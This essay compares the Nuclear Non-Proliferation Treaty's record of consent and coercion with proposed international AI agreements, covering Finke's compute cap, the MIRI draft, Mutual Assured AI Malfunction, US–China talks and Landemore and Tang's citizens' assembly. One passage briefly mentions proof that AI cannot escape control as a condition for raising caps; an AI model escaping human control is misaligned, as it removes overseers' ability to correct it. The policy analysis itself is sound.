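If states kept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only because stronger ones forced them to, their membership would be weak evidence of consent. Researchers have tried to test this by comparing members with non-members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a count of 13 such studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

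Comparing members with non-members is difficult because governments choose whether to join. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and signed willingly. Others wanted them but signed under pressure or in exchange for technology, then found the inspections hard to evade. Still others regretted a previous government's decision to sign but feared the alarm that leaving would cause. All of them appear in the data as members without weapons, and those that were tempted to build weapons have good reason to hide it.

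Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then paired members with non-members whose country-years looked alike on this and other measures. In the matched sample, non-members had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

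That is nearly a sixfold difference, but matching can only account for factors researchers can measure. If governments that secretly wanted the bomb tended to stay out, the treaty would look more effective than it was. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks statistics may be unable to settle the question. The estimate is good evidence that the treaty had some effect, though it cannot show whether members held back willingly.

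### Superpower collusion and pressure on allies

Two older explanations of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty disagree about whether states consented to it freely. One describes a grand bargain that most states accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and the other a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. Coe and Vaynman combined the two in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the superpowers had to coerce a few determined states and could do so only because most others complied voluntarily, and that the voluntary members, in turn, needed to know that the holdouts would be coerced.

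Washington and Moscow had to cooperate because neither wanted to bear the burden of enforcement while the other took advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two were willing to do so because their newly nuclear-armed allies had become harder to manage, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. They support this with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or comply.

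In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that unruly allies were the main reason the superpowers changed course. He thinks they did so because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow worried much more about West Germany than about China. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks what would happen if the United States stopped paying for enforcement, or if China did not share the old Soviet interest in it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is already eroding the cooperation the regime depended on.

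Whichever cause mattered most, the account suggests that a US–China understanding on AI could be effective without being fair. The two governments would need most countries to comply willingly, so those countries' grievances would make the understanding harder to enforce. This gives Washington and Beijing a practical reason to offer decent terms, besides any moral one.

Allies faced pressure too. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's nuclear ambitions between 1954 and 1969, found that a protector may have to threaten to abandon its ally as well as reassure it, whereas the common view is that American protection kept allies from wanting the bomb. West Germany faced a large Soviet army across its border and depended on American troops, so it could not take a threat of abandonment lightly. It signed the NPT in November 1969.

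Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance* covers West Germany, Japan and South Korea. According to a review published by HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, he finds that coercion mattered less than people assume and that an ally's economic or technological dependence worked better. This is closer than it looks to accounts that emphasise threats, because a government that relies on a protector for reactors and trade can work out what it would lose by defying it without being told.

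West Germany's case shows how hard it is to sort pressure into offers and threats. The United States had no duty to station troops there indefinitely, so keeping them there looks like an offer. But West Germany had built its defence around those troops, so the prospect of losing them also looks like a threat. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on a rented American model would be in much the same position, and its supplier might be able to pressure it without ever making a threat.

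### Whether American protection did the work

The Washington Free Beacon went further in 2026, arguing that American power had done far more than the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that an AI version of it would fail because Washington cannot offer a similar guarantee. Most allies held back because they expected the United States to defend them, while Israel built the bomb when American support was uncertain. The treaty did not deter Pakistan or North Korea. Many people in South Korea now want nuclear weapons, and politicians in Japan openly discuss them, because they doubt American protection.

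Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) describes how Washington persuaded its allies during the Cold War that having their own nuclear weapons would be costly and risky, and that American protection was the better choice.

The argument does not explain why Sweden, which was neutral, and Egypt and Indonesia, which had no American guarantee, never built the bomb. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, offers a reason that fits these countries better. It describes the treaty's strategic core as states' expectation that their peers will also show restraint.

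The count of four new nuclear states is also weaker evidence for the treaty's success than it seems. Of the four, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built a bomb, and Israel probably had a usable weapon before the treaty opened for signature. States that wanted the bomb had reason to stay outside, so the treaty does not deserve full credit for the other members' restraint.

American protection and the treaty complemented each other. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), American guarantees dissuaded allies from starting their own nuclear programmes, which allowed them to support the NPT. West Germany could renounce nuclear weapons because it was protected, and it did so in a treaty that its neighbours, including the Soviet Union, could rely on.

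The Free Beacon is right that no similar guarantee is on offer for AI, since a guarantor cannot strike back at a hacker it cannot identify. An AI bargain would have to rely more on the other reason for restraint, the expectation that other states will hold back too. Inspections and limits on the leading states themselves are therefore more important than they were in 1968.

### Leaving the treaty, and staying in it

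North Korea's departure shows how little the NPT does to punish a state that leaves. After North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, the Security Council merely asked it to reconsider. The United States then negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The Council imposed no penalty when North Korea left for good in January 2003, and adopted its first sanctions only in October 2006, after a nuclear test.

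Iran stayed in the treaty and was attacked. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA. That is more than ten times the approximate amount from which the agency considers a bomb could be made. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, while Iran was negotiating with the United States, and American aircraft later bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to the uranium.

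A second war began in late February 2026, again during negotiations. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) notes that talking to Washington had not protected Iran, and that other governments may conclude Iran would have been safer with a bomb. Prominent figures in Tehran called for leaving the treaty and building a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* had named Iran as the country most likely to leave the treaty in 2026. In November, Iran's foreign ministry still described the country as a party, despite the pressure from parliament.

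Iran's breaches were serious, and a government might equally conclude that approaching the bomb invites an attack. But the NPT does not authorise any party to use force against another. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, which may then authorise force, but the Council had not done so in 2025. Israel had never accepted the treaty's limits itself. Iran's experience gives a state considering an AI agreement little reason to think that keeping inspectors in the country would make it safer.

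### Exit and outsiders in the AI proposals

Designers of AI agreements have had to decide how freely members can withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty itself. Most deal only with a member that wants to leave early.

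He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, such as proof that developers can prevent AI from escaping control or helping with mass murder. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

This default protects doubters better than the NPT's did, because nobody could make a temporary promise permanent against a party's will. But a company that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the final year preparing to race.

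A party could leave sooner after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories could withdraw before an outsider finished building one. He would remove the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That makes sense for the leaders, who would no longer need to keep up with anyone. But a state asked to forgo frontier AI would find it harder to escape bad terms as the agreement succeeded more widely.

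Finke also expects the signatories to press other states to join, on the grounds that the danger threatens everyone. Most of those states would have had no part in writing the terms.

The MIRI draft goes much further. Its parties would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from outsiders. Given credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, they could escalate from trade restrictions and sanctions to cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, destroying data centres. These measures would apply even to states that had never signed. A party that wanted to leave would first have to help the others make sure it could not build the forbidden systems afterwards.

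Under those rules, a state that declines membership is still bound by the prohibition. MIRI's premise, if true, would justify this, because nobody has a right to build something that will probably kill everyone, and a threat to stop it resembles self-defence more than robbery. A state that doubts the premise would see two powerful countries claiming a right to bomb its computers. The draft would be easier to defend if an independent body had to confirm the evidence before anyone used force, except in the most urgent cases.

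Some strategists would do without agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert interference with training, and would attack power supplies or data centres if necessary. The three think rivals could already do this, and that making the threat clearer would deter such attempts.

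| Arrangement | How a state leaves | What a state outside faces |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months' notice, with reasons | Limits on nuclear trade |
| Finke's proposal | Four months' notice, or when the term ends | Pressure to sign |
| MIRI draft | Only after giving up the means to build forbidden AI | Loss of chip supplies; force as a last resort |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody has joined, so nobody can leave | Sabotage of any project that rivals fear enough |

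Deterrence by sabotage requires no treaty or inspections, but rivals would have to agree on which projects justify an attack. Otherwise, each could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Iran's case suggests another weakness, because the attacks there destroyed equipment but also deprived the world of its best information about the uranium. Model weights are even easier to hide than uranium, since a copy can survive the destruction of the building where developers trained the model. Small states would have the least protection, since they could neither sabotage an American project nor deter an attack on their own projects.

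### Who is writing the terms

No government has yet proposed a draft AI treaty like those of 1965, but several forums could produce one. The most powerful is a dialogue between the United States and China that includes no other country. Axios reported that the United States announced this "Super Intelligence Dialogue", along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, in September 2026 after a summit between Trump and Xi. Beijing calls the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue.

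The five permanent members of the fifteen-member Security Council are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. On 23 September, according to the Associated Press, the Council heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies might one day benefit from a non-proliferation bargain. India, Brazil and South Africa, three of the largest states that might have to forgo something under such a bargain, had no seat on the Council that year and so could not vote there.

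The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state and held its first meeting in Geneva in July. The General Assembly created it in 2025 along with a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence. Neither can make binding rules, and both exclude military AI. The United States voted against the panel's appointment.

The more power an AI forum has to settle terms, the less say it gives the states being asked to forgo frontier AI. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews from the citizens' movement Eumans, objects to terms set by "a handful of companies and two governments". The NPT's drafting was also unequal, but eight non-aligned states took part in the Geneva negotiations, and the final text included a duty to negotiate on disarmament that one of them had proposed. No AI forum with the power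 to settle terms now gives a comparable role to the states being asked to hold back.

### Landemore and Tang's citizens' assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, calls for a global citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies consist of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations.

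Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang describe a race between American companies inside a race between the United States and China. The companies fear losing to each other, and they and their government resist binding rules because they fear losing to China. If the race between the countries ended, the companies would lose their best excuse for resisting them.

They compare both races to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but each can catch a hare alone. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter chases a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay, so the remedy is assurance rather than force. In AI, the stag is a frontier that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

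Whether that comparison holds depends on what a lead is worth. Gan's example gave a country 2.5 if both paused, 1.0 if both raced, 3.2 if it cheated successfully and 0.6 if it paused alone. With those values, racing pays better whatever the other country does, so trust is not enough. Now suppose a successful cheat gets only 2.0, because the model it rushed to build might harm it too. If *p* is the chance that the other country pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

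2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) ≥ 2.0*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be at least 0.44. Each country would then need only moderate confidence in the other. Landemore and Tang believe governments are in this second situation, since a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he believes he is in the first.

Assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help with verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the risk levels they check, so Landemore and Tang conclude that the evaluators cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly with no stake in the race could serve as the credible witness.

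Landemore (2023) argued in Fortune for a global, democratic approach to governing AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes two recent five-year forecasts about AI for assuming that a few people will decide for everyone else.

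An assembly would give people in the states asked to forgo frontier AI a say that their governments may not give them. If its 1,000 members were chosen in proportion to population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. That would reverse the balance in the current talks, but it would also give the US government a reason to ignore the result. Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, which claims Taiwan and would be especially wary of a body that a Taiwanese official had helped to design.

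The assembly's verdict on compliance might also lack credibility, because ordinary citizens would need experts to tell them whether a data centre had broken a compute cap, and whoever chose the experts would influence the verdict. Citizens can judge for themselves whether a bargain is fair, so the assembly seems better suited to judging the terms than to witnessing compliance.

Others dispute who should organise such a discussion. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to do it, because their products could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. That would reach far more people than a lottery could, but it would let the companies frame the questions about their own restraint. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that the debate focuses on deliberation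 and random selection and neglects other ideas of democracy. It starts instead from "contentious publics", groups that organise and fight for what they want. The states asked to forgo nuclear weapons in the 1960s won their concessions in roughly that way, by refusing to accept the superpowers' first draft.

National citizens' assemblies seem to matter most when someone with power has agreed in advance to respond. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, parliament called a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter", but he later rejected some, and others were weakened. A global assembly would have no parliament or electorate behind it. It could not consent on any state's behalf, so governments would still have to sign, and the states asked to forgo frontier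 AI would still need the right to refuse.
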